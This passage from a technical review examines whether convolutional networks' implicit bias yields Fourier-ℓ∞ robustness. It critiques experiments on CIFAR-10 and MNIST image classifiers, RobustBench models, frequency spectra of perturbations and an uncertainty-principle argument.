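A closer control would train a linear convolutional network on the same images as the nonlinear one, with the same initialisation and number of steps, and compare its margin with that of the exact solution. The shortfall would roughly estimate the effect of limited training time. For CIFAR-10, this would require using two classes and fewer than 3,072 images, because each image has 3,072 values and a linear classifier can almost always separate a set with fewer images than values per image. The full training set has 50,000 images, and the theorem doesn't apply if no linear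 classifier fits them all.

### Kernel size and depth

The network in the synthetic experiment has a single convolution layer with a kernel as wide as the input. *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Adversarial Robustness* (ICML 2025) uses the theory of implicit bias to derive upper and lower bounds on the robustness of linear convolutional networks with different kernel sizes and depths. It concludes that robustness decreases as either kernel size or depth increases. According to its abstract, experiments on popular image datasets closely follow these trends, but the abstract doesn't name the datasets or the attack norm, or give numerical results.

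How this result fits with the corollary depends partly on the norm. A fully trained two-layer network with a full-width kernel has the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin of any linear classifier. If robustness fell steadily with kernel size, the same network would be the least robust two-layer network. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different things, such as different norms, or margins on training points in one case and accuracy on test images in the other.

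Different norms would be enough. A kernel one pixel wide only multiplies the image by a constant, so a two-layer network with such a kernel has the same bias as a fully connected one, towards the largest ℓ2 margin. Widening the kernel to the full input replaces this with the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin. Gradient descent favours a small sum of squared layer weights, and minimising that sum for the training point (3, 1, 3, 1) gives the following margins:

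| Kernel width | Fourier-ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 3.33 | 4.47 |
| 2 pixels | 4 | 4 |
| 3 pixels | 3.83 | 4.16 |
| 4 pixels (full width) | 4 | 4 |

This network is more robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks and less robust to ℓ2 attacks with the widest kernel than with the narrowest. The change isn't steady in either column, because a two-pixel kernel can cancel the stripe completely, while the best three-pixel kernel lets some of it through. A general trend or a pair of bounds can still hold when individual cases move in the opposite direction.

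The result on depth is easier to reconcile with the corollary. Two layers with a full-width kernel already give the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin, so adding more can only leave it unchanged or reduce it. The plain linear model is the best possible against ℓ2 attacks, so convolution layers can't improve on it either. It doesn't follow from either argument that robustness falls with every additional layer.

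If the trends carry over to nonlinear networks, a test of the Fourier-ℓ∞ prediction has to hold kernel size and depth fixed. Otherwise, a difference caused by a wider kernel could look like the effect of an activation function. Kernel size may also change which frequencies a perturbation uses, but this is separate from how large the perturbation has to be.

There is some evidence on kernel size from nonlinear networks, though it comes from spatial attacks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested residual networks, which are deep convolutional networks with connections that skip over some layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The networks had three stages, and the study tried all 64 combinations of 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 pixel kernels across them. Larger kernels did not generally improve robustness. They began to help noticeably when the images were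 enlarged to 128×128 pixels, but the networks were consistently less robust on enlarged images than on small ones, and the study recommends staying with 3×3. Even the largest kernels tested are far from the full width that the theorem assumes, since 9×9 pixels cover less than a tenth of a CIFAR image.

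## Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks on standard and robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks

Faghri and colleagues also ran the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack on nonlinear CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers with downloadable models. The first version of their paper, from February 2021, and the workshop version report each network's accuracy at a fixed limit, ε = 8/255. The second version, from June 2021, estimates the largest ε that each network withstands. All the networks are convolutional, so the experiments can test the optimality claim (that standard training gives the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin) but not the architecture claim, which needs a fully connected network for comparison.

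### Accuracy at ε = 8/255

The baseline is a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. The other four networks were adversarially trained with spatial attacks. Two of them, from Wu et al. (2020) and Carmon et al. (2019), were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and two, from Wu et al. (2020) and Augustin et al. (2020), against ℓ2 attacks. None of the four was trained on Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations. The last column of the table gives accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on the unmodified test images.

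| Network | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Fourier-ℓ∞ attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 23.40% | 24.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 88.25% | 82.33% | 93.3% |
| Carmon and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 89.69% | 83.86% | 93.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | ℓ2 | 88.51% | 84.17% | 95.1% |
| Augustin and colleagues | ℓ2 | 91.08% | 86.84% | 95.3% |

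The standard network loses 71 points of accuracy, while the others lose between 4 and 6. In the workshop version, Faghri and colleagues take the standard network's remaining 23.40% accuracy as a sign of some robustness. But they conclude that the implicit bias of nonlinear convolutional networks is "not exactly Fourier-ℓ∞", because the adversarially trained networks do much better.

The 23.40% is hard to interpret on its own. A fully connected network trained on the same images might keep more or less than that, and a stronger search might lower the figure. The conclusion about implicit bias rests on a much larger difference, but the theory does not describe accuracy at 8/255.

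### Accuracy and margin can disagree

The margin depends only on the training image nearest the decision boundary. Accuracy at 8/255 is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that lie more than 8/255 from the boundary. The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier has three training points, all at distance 3 from its boundary, and another has three at distances 2, 10 and 10. The first has the larger margin, but attacks with ε = 4 can make it misclassify all three points, while the second still classifies two correctly.

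The workshop version acknowledges part of this problem. It notes that 8/255 exceeds the maximal ε of all five networks, and that the theory gives no guarantees above the maximal ε or on test data.

The ranking of real networks changes with ε. In a separate experiment with spatial ℓ∞ attacks, Faghri and colleagues adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with different values of ε. At a given test ε, the network trained with that value was the most robust. A network can therefore do well at 8/255 because it was trained on perturbations of about that size, even if it doesn't have the largest margin.

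Applying the strict definition of maximal robustness to the training set would create a different problem, because the definition allows no errors and a useful test has to tolerate a few. Standard networks of this size usually fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while adversarially trained networks often misclassify some of them. A single error means that no positive ε meets the definition, so the standard network would be rated more robust however fragile it was.

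### The largest ε that costs one point of accuracy

In the second version of the paper, Faghri and colleagues attacked the test images for each network with perturbation limits ε from 0 to 8/255 in steps of 0.5/255. (The paper prints a multiplication sign where it evidently means division.) They recorded the largest ε at which accuracy was at most one percentage point below the network's clean accuracy. The attack ran for 20 iterations without restarts.

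The list contains 25 distinct models, one of which appears twice. One is the standard network, ten were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, eight against ℓ2 attacks, and six to resist natural corruptions such as noise and blur.

This protocol is closer to measuring a margin, although it still uses test images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 of them, so the one-point threshold depends on the 100 correctly classified images that are easiest to attack, whereas accuracy at 8/255 depends more on typical images. The search also finds a separate threshold for each network, so it doesn't favour networks that suit one particular ε.

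Measuring each network against its own clean accuracy biases the comparison in favor of the less accurate one. A network with 88% clean accuracy already misclassifies many of the hardest images, so an attack on those images can't lower its accuracy further. The standard network classifies more of them correctly, but probably by small margins, and misclassifying 100 of them under attack is enough to determine its ε. It could therefore appear less robust because of images that the other network never classified correctly.

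This bias can't explain the results at 8/255. The standard network's clean accuracy is 3.7 to 6.5 points higher than the other four networks'. Even if the attack erased that whole advantage, about 65 of the 71 points would remain unexplained.

Faghri and colleagues plot the largest ε for each model without printing the values, and they don't say in their discussion where the standard network falls. They report that the corruption-trained models are about as robust as the adversarially trained ones. This similarity may be partly due to the coarse steps in ε. If accuracy fell in proportion to ε, the four adversarially trained networks in the table would lose their first percentage point of accuracy between 1.4/255 and 1.9/255, a range only one step wide. The standard network would do so at about 0.1/255, below the smallest nonzero value tested. These estimates are rough because accuracy may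 not fall linearly.

The ℓ2-trained networks' good results at small ε are unsurprising. Every Fourier perturbation with a limit of up to 2.3/255 has an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, the usual limit in ℓ2 adversarial training, so it belongs to the set of perturbations these networks trained against. ℓ∞ training at 8/255 covers every Fourier perturbation only up to a limit of 0.25/255, because a Fourier perturbation can concentrate its strength on a single pixel. The ℓ∞-trained networks are nevertheless robust well beyond that limit.

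### Networks trained on natural corruptions

If the corruption-trained networks match the adversarially trained ones, a network can resist small Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations without training on worst-case perturbations. Two of the six corruption-trained models, both by Kireev and colleagues, do use a form of adversarial training called RLAT, although Faghri and colleagues describe all six as having none. RLAT limits changes in the network's internal features instead of changes in the pixels.

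The other four fit the description better. Three use AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted copies of each training image, and one adds Gaussian noise to half of the training images. Like a full-strength Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation, Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, but its phases are random, while the attack's phases are chosen to do the most damage. Training on such noise plausibly also helps against the attack, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

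Testing the optimality claim requires comparing these models with the standard network. Standard training would not be optimal if adversarial training, or training with noise or blended images, gave a network of the same architecture a larger Fourier-ℓ∞ margin. Similar results for corruption training and adversarial training show only that neither has a clear advantage over the other.

### Near-zero accuracy at 20/255

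The second version also reports that all the models have almost zero accuracy at ε = 20/255, which Faghri and colleagues still consider perceptually small. At this limit, a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of 4.3, almost nine times the usual limit in ℓ2 training, and change pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 20 intensity steps. Near-zero accuracy at that size provides little information about margins, which depend on how the networks behave at much smaller limits.

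The collapse is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. The four adversarially trained networks in the table are also among the models in the second version. At 8/255 they keep 93% to 95% of their clean accuracy. If they have almost none left at 20/255, nearly every image they classify correctly must be between 8/255 and 20/255 from the decision boundary. These distances usually vary much more between images.

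One possible explanation is that the attack became stronger between the two versions. If so, the figures of 82% to 87% overstate how robust the networks are at 8/255. The standard network's 23.40% would also be too high, so the large gap might remain, but its size would be uncertain. Running one implementation of the attack at every limit from 0 to 20/255 would show whether this is the explanation.

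### Does this refute the optimality claim?

A clean counterexample would be an adversarially trained network with the same architecture and training images as the standard network but a larger margin. No network in the table meets all of these conditions. Both ℓ∞-trained networks are WideResNet-28-10s, like the standard network, but their developers added images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. Augustin and colleagues used both extra images and a different architecture. Wu and colleagues trained their ℓ2 network on only the CIFAR-10 training set, but it has 34 layers instead of 28.

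Still, that last network keeps 84.17% accuracy under attack, 61 percentage points more than the standard network. Extra data can't explain this difference, and six more layers are unlikely to. There is also no obvious reason why a test set would reverse the order of two networks that differ so much. The most natural explanation is that adversarial training moves the decision boundary much farther from most images, in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm as well as in the norm used for training.

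Unfinished training could also contribute, as it seems to in the linear networks. In his thesis, Faghri investigated why the linear convolutional network fell slightly short of the best possible margin. He could eliminate the gap in two-dimensional problems by tuning the scale of the initial weights, but a suitable scale was harder to find in 100 dimensions. He also ruled out numerical precision and the scaling of the Fourier transform as causes. The gap seems to come from finite training time, although he acknowledges that the original theory may be missing a condition.

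It is unknown how far a 28-layer nonlinear network is from its infinite-training limit. Even if such a network would become maximally robust with vastly more training, the optimality claim looks wrong for the networks people actually train. The claim remains untested in the limit itself, because neither protocol measures margins on the training set or checks whether they are still growing.

The second version omits the table and the conclusion about implicit bias, and instead lists extending the theory to nonlinear networks as an open problem. It includes another result that departs from the linear theory, though for spatial ℓ∞ attacks. In a linear model, an explicit penalty on the weights leads to the largest margin as the penalty becomes very weak. On CIFAR-10, Faghri and colleagues used TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and perturbed images, and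 found that robustness fell as they weakened the penalty. They suspect that a larger network and longer training would reverse this trend.

A better test of the optimality claim would be to train two copies of one network on the same images, one normally and one adversarially with Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, until both fit nearly all the images. The next step would be to attack the training images at closely spaced values of ε and compare the two accuracy curves. If the adversarially trained copy were more accurate at every ε, including the smallest, the claim would fail. This test would avoid the complications of extra data and test images.

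### The same networks under spatial attacks

RobustBench publishes spatial accuracies for these networks. It lists each adversarially trained network only under the type of attack used in its training, so the table has gaps. The spatial figures are rounded.

| Network | Fourier-ℓ∞, 8/255 | Spatial ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 23.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 82.33% | 60% | – |
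| Carmon and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 83.86% | 60% | – |
| Wu and colleagues, ℓ2 | 84.17% | – | 74% |
| Augustin and colleagues, ℓ2 | 86.84% | – | 73% |

At 8/255, the Fourier attack reduces accuracy less than the spatial ℓ∞ attack on all three networks that have figures for both. This is not simply because its perturbations are smaller overall, since both attacks allow an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. The result holds even for the ℓ∞-trained networks, which were trained against spatial attacks but not Fourier ones.

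Part of the difference may come from the search for adversarial examples. RobustBench uses the full AutoAttack collection, while Faghri and colleagues used two of its components. Their attack may also have been weaker in the first version than in the second.

The theory makes no prediction about how different attacks affect the same classifier, so the standard network's 23.40%, compared with 0%, doesn't support it. The ordering isn't specific to standard training, since the adversarially trained networks show it too.

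The ℓ2 column is more informative about the networks. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 damages the ℓ2-trained networks more than a Fourier attack does, even though the Fourier perturbations can be more than three times as long. To first order, the ℓ2 attack raises the loss by 0.5‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient, and the Fourier attack raises it by (8/255)‖F(g)‖₁. The Fourier attack is weaker only if ‖F(g)‖₁/(√d‖g‖₂), the measure of concentration in frequency introduced earlier, is below 0.29, compared with about 0.89 for a gradient with no structure.

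A gradient spread evenly over about 250 of the 3,072 Fourier coefficients, and zero in the rest, would give 0.29, for example. The Fourier attack would then put most of its strength into frequencies that hardly affect the network. If the first-order estimate is roughly right and the Fourier search was adequate, these ℓ2-trained networks depend on a small part of the spectrum, though not necessarily because of convolution.

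Faghri and colleagues also found that, on the standard network, spatial ℓ∞ perturbations resemble random noise over the whole image, while Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations concentrate on details of the object. This is partly because each step of the spatial attack changes every pixel equally, while the Fourier attack can concentrate its changes in one part of the image. On the adversarially trained networks, the perturbations were qualitatively different from those on the standard network but were also concentrated on the object.

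### Attacks limited to low or high frequencies

Faghri and colleagues also confined the attack to low or high frequencies. Against the standard network, a high-frequency attack worked at ε = 8/255, but a low-frequency attack failed, so they raised ε to 50/255 for low frequencies. Their other examples use 45/255 for low frequencies and 15/255 for high ones. They conclude that high-frequency attacks succeed with smaller perturbations. They illustrate this with individual images and give no success rates for the test set.

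The two limits are not directly comparable, because an image has many more high frequencies than low ones. If the low band contains every frequency up to 8 cycles per image, it has 197 of the coefficients in a 32×32 channel, and the high band has the other 827. To first order, an attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's coefficient magnitudes in the attacked band. If a network were equally sensitive to every frequency, a low-frequency attack would therefore need an ε about 4.2 times as large as a high-frequency attack to raise the loss by the same amount.

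The ratios between the paper's limits fall on both sides of this value. The ratio of 50/255 to 8/255 is 6.3, which would suggest that the network is less sensitive to low frequencies, but the ratio of 45/255 to 15/255 is 3, which would suggest that it is more sensitive to them. The limits in either pair may not be the smallest that work, and a different cut-off would change the neutral ratio. So the need for a large ε at low frequencies is weak evidence about how sensitive the network is to each frequency.

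The low-frequency attack seems to need larger pixel changes. With the same cut-off, a full-strength low-frequency perturbation at 50/255 changes pixel values by about 22 intensity steps on average, compared with 7 for a high-frequency one at 8/255. Results from other methods do not all agree. Faghri and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues that measured larger margins at high frequencies than at low ones.

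These attacks also don't show how robust training changes a network's sensitivity, because the examples for adversarially trained networks use the same two limits, 45/255 and 15/255, and don't establish where each attack begins to fail.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a direct Fourier-ℓ∞ test on MNIST, or a replication of the CIFAR-10 results in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on frequency and robustness generally limits changes to pixels rather than to Fourier coefficients. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) analyses convolutional networks and vision transformers with attacks bounded in an ℓp norm. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) measures how perturbation energy is distributed over frequencies, but tests robustness with spatial ℓ∞ attacks.

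*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) is closer to the band-limited experiments. It attacks vision-language models and filters the perturbation to a chosen frequency band at every step. The limit is again spatial: no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. All three versions of the attack, each with a different frequency constraint, were highly effective on a sample of 400, so the models' weakness is not confined to one band.

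This is consistent with the failure of the low-frequency attack at 8/255 in the earlier experiment, even ignoring the difference in models. On a 32×32 image, a single wave that changes pixel values by up to 8/255 has Fourier coefficients of magnitude 128/255. A spatial limit of 8/255 therefore allows a much stronger low-frequency wave than the Fourier limit of 50/255 that Faghri and colleagues needed.

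## Frequency spectra of networks trained on CIFAR and MNIST

The RobustBench networks are all convolutional, so attacks on them cannot show whether convolution changes which frequencies a network uses. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compares convolutional networks with other architectures trained on the same images. It examines the Fourier spectra of each network's end-to-end weights and of the ordinary pixel perturbations used to attack it. The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), adds two datasets and networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

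These experiments test the sparsity claim, that the end-to-end weights have few large Fourier coefficients. They provide only indirect evidence about Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness, because none of the attacks limits the size of a Fourier coefficient.

### Four architectures

The preprint compares four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected, full-width convolutional, bounded-width convolutional (with the small kernels used in practice) and locally connected. The locally connected network also takes small patches as input, but each position has its own weights instead of sharing one kernel. Comparing it with the bounded-width network separates the effect of small patches from the effect of sharing weights.

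Each kind of network has a shallow version with one hidden layer and a deep version with three, both with and without ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. A final linear layer produces the class scores, so the shallow linear networks have two layers, as in the corollary. The deep linear networks have four layers, and the theory's penalty for that depth has exponent 1/2.

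Most of the linear networks reach 41% test accuracy, but the deep full-width network reaches 36% and the locally connected one 35%. With ReLU, the fully connected and full-width networks both reach 52%, the locally connected one 54% and the bounded-width one 63%.

The main attack is projected gradient descent on the pixels, with a spatial ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 1,000 steps. It fooled all of these networks on every test image. Ortega Caro and colleagues report the same pattern of spectra for attacks that limit the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm.

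Multiplying the layers together gives the end-to-end weights only for a linear network. In a ReLU network, the active units depend on the image, so Ortega Caro and colleagues used the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input image, known as a saliency map. They checked that the two calculations agree for linear networks, up to a constant.

In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image gives the weights of the linear function the network computes near that image. These weights can vary between images, so the preprint shows spectra averaged over images. A sparse average suggests that the individual spectra peak at the same frequencies. A dense average is harder to interpret, because it could also come from sparse spectra with peaks at different frequencies.

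### Linear networks: sparse only at full width

The table gives the norms for the linear networks. The ratio columns give the Fourier-ℓ1 norm divided by the ℓ2 norm, so a lower value again means a sparser spectrum.

| Linear network | Weights, Fourier-ℓ1 norm | Weights, ratio | Perturbations, Fourier-ℓ1 norm | Perturbations, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2,232 | 4.1 | 506 | 24.4 |
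| Full-width | 1,598 | 2.9 | 376 | 21.5 |
| Bounded-width | 2,623 | 5.2 | 556 | 26.9 |
| Deep fully connected | 2,168 | 3.9 | 504 | 24.2 |
| Deep full-width | 1,418 | 2.7 | 265 | 15.5 |
| Deep bounded-width | 2,392 | 4.8 | 550 | 26.8 |

(The absolute numbers are not comparable with the limits of the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack. Under an orthonormal transform, a perturbation within 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, but the preprint reports values around 20, so its transform probably leaves out the scaling factor.)

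The full-width networks behave as the theory suggests. Their weights have a Fourier-ℓ1 norm 28% below that of the fully connected network when shallow and 35% below when deep. For the perturbations, the norm is 26% lower in the shallow case and 47% lower in the deep case.

The weights of the bounded-width convolutional networks have a larger Fourier-ℓ1 norm than those of the fully connected networks, by 18% for shallow networks and 10% for deep ones. A caption in the preprint states that convolutional models have the smaller norm, but in the reported results, this is true only for full-width kernels. This is a serious problem for applying the theory in practice, because nearly all convolutional networks in use have small kernels.

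These norms alone don't determine the shallow networks' margins, which also depend on the scores the networks gave their training points. The preprint doesn't report those scores, and equal test accuracy doesn't imply that they are equal. If they were, the full-width network's Fourier-ℓ∞ margin would be about 40% larger than the fully connected network's, and the bounded-width network's about 15% smaller.

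There is also some doubt that the linear results confirm the theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues, although Ortega Caro and colleagues describe them as experimental confirmation. The theorem applies only if the classifier can fit every training image, and a linear classifier with 41% test accuracy almost certainly can't fit all 50,000. When no linear classifier can fit them all, there is normally a single best one, and all of these architectures can represent it, because a small kernel can pass the image on unchanged and leave the rest to the final layer. With enough training, all the networks should therefore arrive at that classifier.

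The differences in the table would then come from the path training takes and the point where it stops. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained each network for at least 40 epochs, or passes through the training set, and kept the epoch with the highest accuracy. In a full-width network, strong frequencies grow faster than weak ones throughout training, so one would expect a sparser spectrum along the way, though this differs from the result the theorem describes.

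### Nonlinear networks

For networks with activation functions, the preprint gives norms only for the perturbations:

| Nonlinear network | Fourier-ℓ1 norm | Ratio to ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width | 405 | 19.7 |
| Fully connected | 534 | 24.2 |
| Locally connected | 588 | 26.3 |
| ResNet18 | 627 | 27.9 |
| VGG19 | 651 | 27.9 |
| Bounded-width | 665 | 27.0 |
| Shallow ResNet | 709 | 26.9 |

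The full-width network again has the sparsest perturbations, with a norm 24% below the fully connected network's. Both have 52% test accuracy, so the difference is unlikely to reflect how well they learned the task. This is the best evidence in the preprint that the bias toward sparse spectra persists in networks with activation functions.

All four networks with small shared kernels, including the standard designs ResNet18 and VGG19, have denser perturbations than the fully connected network. The caption to these numbers states the opposite for the bounded-width network.

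Caro and colleagues also plot the norms of the weights for fully connected and full-width networks, with and without activation functions. They report that the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the full-width weights depends on depth, while the ℓ2 norm of the fully connected weights does not. The theory predicts this difference, but many mechanisms could make a norm change with depth. The change was also small in the linear networks above, at 11% for the full-width network, with a reported spread of similar size.

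### Do the perturbations follow the weights?

If an attack exploits the frequencies in the end-to-end weights, its spectrum should resemble that of the weights. Ortega Caro and colleagues computed Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly the two spectra rank frequencies by strength. The correlations range from 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and from 0.28 to 0.50 for nonlinear ones.

These values are modest, especially for linear networks, whose weights are known exactly. The preprint says theory predicts perturbations proportional to the weights. It attributes the shortfall to attacks only having to alter the image enough to change the answer, which may leave some features unused.

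A simpler explanation is that proportionality holds only for ℓ2 attacks, since the worst spatial ℓ∞ perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. For the four-pixel weights (3, 1, 3, 1) used earlier, this perturbation changes brightness uniformly and lacks the alternating stripe in the weights. So a spatial ℓ∞ perturbation can have a quite different spectrum from the weights even when the attack is optimal.

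A positive correlation isn't strong evidence of a link either. All the networks learned from photographs, which share an uneven spectrum, so one network's perturbations might also correlate with another network's weights. That comparison would be a useful baseline, but the preprint doesn't include it.

### The shift towards high frequencies

The theory predicts sparse spectra but not which frequencies remain. In the experiments, this clearly depended on kernel size. Perturbations of bounded-width networks had strong high-frequency components, more so in the deep versions, while those of full-width networks did not. Locally connected networks had much less high-frequency energy than bounded-width ones, particularly when deep. Restricting connections to small patches is therefore not enough to produce the shift towards high frequencies, and sharing weights across positions seems to be necessary.

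Caro and colleagues summarise each spectrum by its half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies. Averaged over depths and activation functions, this frequency was higher for small kernels than for full-width ones, and it differed clearly between locally connected and bounded-width networks. The perturbations followed the same pattern as the weights.

They also varied the kernel from 3×3 to the full 32×32 pixels, using greyscale CIFAR-10 images so that the networks could have a single channel throughout, as in the theory. The share of the weights' energy outside a fixed low-frequency band fell as the kernel grew. The effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. The band was arbitrary, as they acknowledge, so the trend is more informative than any particular value.

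The spectrum changes during training. In a ResNet18, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that early perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency, while later ones were smaller and contained higher frequencies. A network may therefore have higher-frequency perturbations simply because it has learned more. This could contribute to the shift in the nonlinear bounded-width network, which was 11 points more accurate than the fully connected one, but it can't easily explain the shift in the linear networks, which both had 41% accuracy.

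### Does the uncertainty principle explain it?

The proposed explanation is that a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies, so a small kernel must let through a wide range of frequencies, including high ones. The preprint presents a theorem that concentrating each kernel's energy in fewer pixels increases the share of high-frequency energy in the end-to-end weights.

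The proof starts from an inequality by Ghobber and Jaming (2009), in *On uncertainty principles in the finite dimensional setting*. Take a set of s pixels and a set of m frequencies, out of d of each, with s·m < d. The inequality states that any pattern w satisfies

‖w‖₂ ≤ C · (norm of w outside the pixels + norm of F(w) outside the frequencies), where C = 1 + 1/(1 − √(sm/d)).

If the m frequencies are the low ones and the kernel is zero outside the s pixels, some of the kernel's energy must lie at high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues extend this result from one kernel to the whole network, using the fact that convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients.

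The inequality sets only a minimum for the high-frequency energy. Shrinking a kernel raises that minimum, but a kernel whose energy already exceeds the new minimum need not change. For the kernels in these experiments, the explicit bound doesn't apply to the measured band. With a 3×3 kernel on a 32×32 image, s is 9 and d is 1,024, so the bound applies only when m is at most 113. A band of the 15 lowest frequencies in each direction, roughly the one in the kernel-size experiment, contains 225.

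A kernel's size also doesn't determine how its energy is distributed across frequencies. A 3×3 kernel that averages its nine pixels has about 17% of its energy outside that band, one that copies the central pixel has 78%, and one that detects fine checkerboards has nearly all of it there. Which of these kernels a network learns depends on training, which the inequality doesn't describe.

The extension to several layers wrongly assumes that the low-frequency share of the combined weights is at most the product of the layers' low-frequency shares. This fails because stacking layers strengthens whichever frequencies are already strong. If two identical kernels each have a low-frequency coefficient of 2 and a high-frequency coefficient of 1, then 80% of each kernel's energy is low-frequency. Their product has coefficients 4 and 1, so 94% of its energy is low-frequency, but the assumed inequality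 allows at most 64%.

The theorem also leaves out the final linear layer, which can suppress any frequency that the kernels let through. The four-pixel example shows how much this matters. For the training point (3, 1, 3, 1), minimising the sum of squared layer weights in a two-layer linear network gives these shares of energy outside the constant part, frequency 0:

| Kernel width | Share in the kernel | Share in the end-to-end weights |
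|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels (full width) | 0% | 0% |
| 3 pixels | 26% | 0.8% |
| 2 pixels | 50% | 0% |
| 1 pixel | 75% | 20% |

A narrower kernel spreads over more frequencies, as the uncertainty principle suggests. The end-to-end weights don't spread steadily as the kernel narrows, since going from three pixels to two removes the stripe.

In the linear theory, a network with a one-pixel kernel has the same bias as a fully connected network. So if shrinking the kernel always pushed the weights to higher frequencies, fully connected networks would have higher-frequency weights than networks with 3×3 kernels. In the experiments, they had lower-frequency weights.

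The argument is still a reasonable heuristic, and it explains why small kernels, unlike full-width kernels, can't select a narrow band of low frequencies. Caro and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models, but even for those models, the evidence for the direction of the shift comes from the experiments.

### MNIST and the role of the data

The shift appeared on CIFAR-100 as well as CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST. In the preprint's MNIST experiment, which used linear networks, the perturbation spectra didn't differ between architectures. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to MNIST's lack of useful high-frequency information. In the journal version, the shift also appeared on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but a different pattern appeared on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

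This fits with how linear networks learn, since training can amplify a frequency that helps with the task but can't use one that is missing from the data. A bounded-width kernel can let high frequencies through, but training doesn't push the final layer to use them if they don't help distinguish the digits. The architecture seems to influence which of the cues in the data a network uses.

The journal version's abstract nevertheless says that convolutional networks have higher-frequency perturbations "independently of the training dataset". The paper's results support this only for datasets whose high frequencies are useful.

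The explanation needs more evidence. Neither version measures how well a classifier can do on MNIST using only high frequencies, and handwritten digits have sharp edges, which contain high frequencies. MNIST also differs from CIFAR in having one colour channel and a much easier task. The same team's CIFAR-10 experiment isolates the role of the data better, because it plants a signal at a chosen frequency in otherwise unchanged images.

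*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes removing information by filtering 30% or 50% of the training images, for example to keep only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. It suggests that such filtering may influence networks only weakly, since they use any predictive cue that remains. Scrambling the phases outside the chosen band had a stronger effect because it disrupts the other bands.

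If the fully connected and full-width networks have similar spectra on MNIST, the data may favour the same few low frequencies under either bias. The MNIST result would then neither support the sparsity prediction nor count against it.

### Larger kernels and vision transformers

If small shared kernels cause the shift, networks without them should have lower-frequency perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues tested this with vision transformers, which split an image into square patches and use attention to combine information across them. They trained versions with 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 patches on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet18 that they stopped training near the same accuracy.

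All three transformers had more of their perturbation energy at low frequencies than the ResNet18, and smaller patches gave higher frequencies. A vision transformer still uses some convolution, because its first layer applies the same weights to every patch. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further at every patch size. Accuracy also fell by about four points in two of the three cases, so less complete learning may explain some of the drop in frequency.

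Caro and colleagues found a similar order among networks trained on ImageNet. Purely convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequency and vision transformers the lowest. Hybrids of the two were in between, as were networks that apply fully connected layers to patches. These ready-made models differ in many ways besides convolution, so the small CIFAR-10 networks provide a cleaner comparison.

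Even so, the attack with a limit of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer in the preprint. Lower-frequency perturbations fooled the transformers about as reliably as higher-frequency ones fooled the ResNet18. Because the attack almost always succeeded, its success rate can't show whether changing the spectrum also changes the margin.

### Frequencies that networks need and frequencies that attacks use

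Gradients show which frequencies a network is sensitive to near an image, but these may not be the frequencies it needs to recognise the image. Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) measured the needed frequencies with a filter for each image in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*. They froze a trained classifier's weights and multiplied every Fourier coefficient of the image by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They then trained these numbers to preserve the correct label, with an ℓ1 penalty that pushes them towards zero. The numbers that stay large form the image's essential frequency map.

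They made a second map from the attacked version of the same image. This time the filter had to preserve the wrong label the attack produced, so the map shows which frequencies the misclassification depends on. The three attacks, which all use the spatial ℓ∞ norm, are projected gradient descent at 8/255 and two methods that look for the smallest successful perturbation.

The networks were a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Basile and colleagues compared the two sets of maps in several ways. The table gives the range of results over the three attacks.

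| Dataset and network | Mean cosine similarity | Linear correlation (SVCCA) | Nonlinear correlation (IdCor) |
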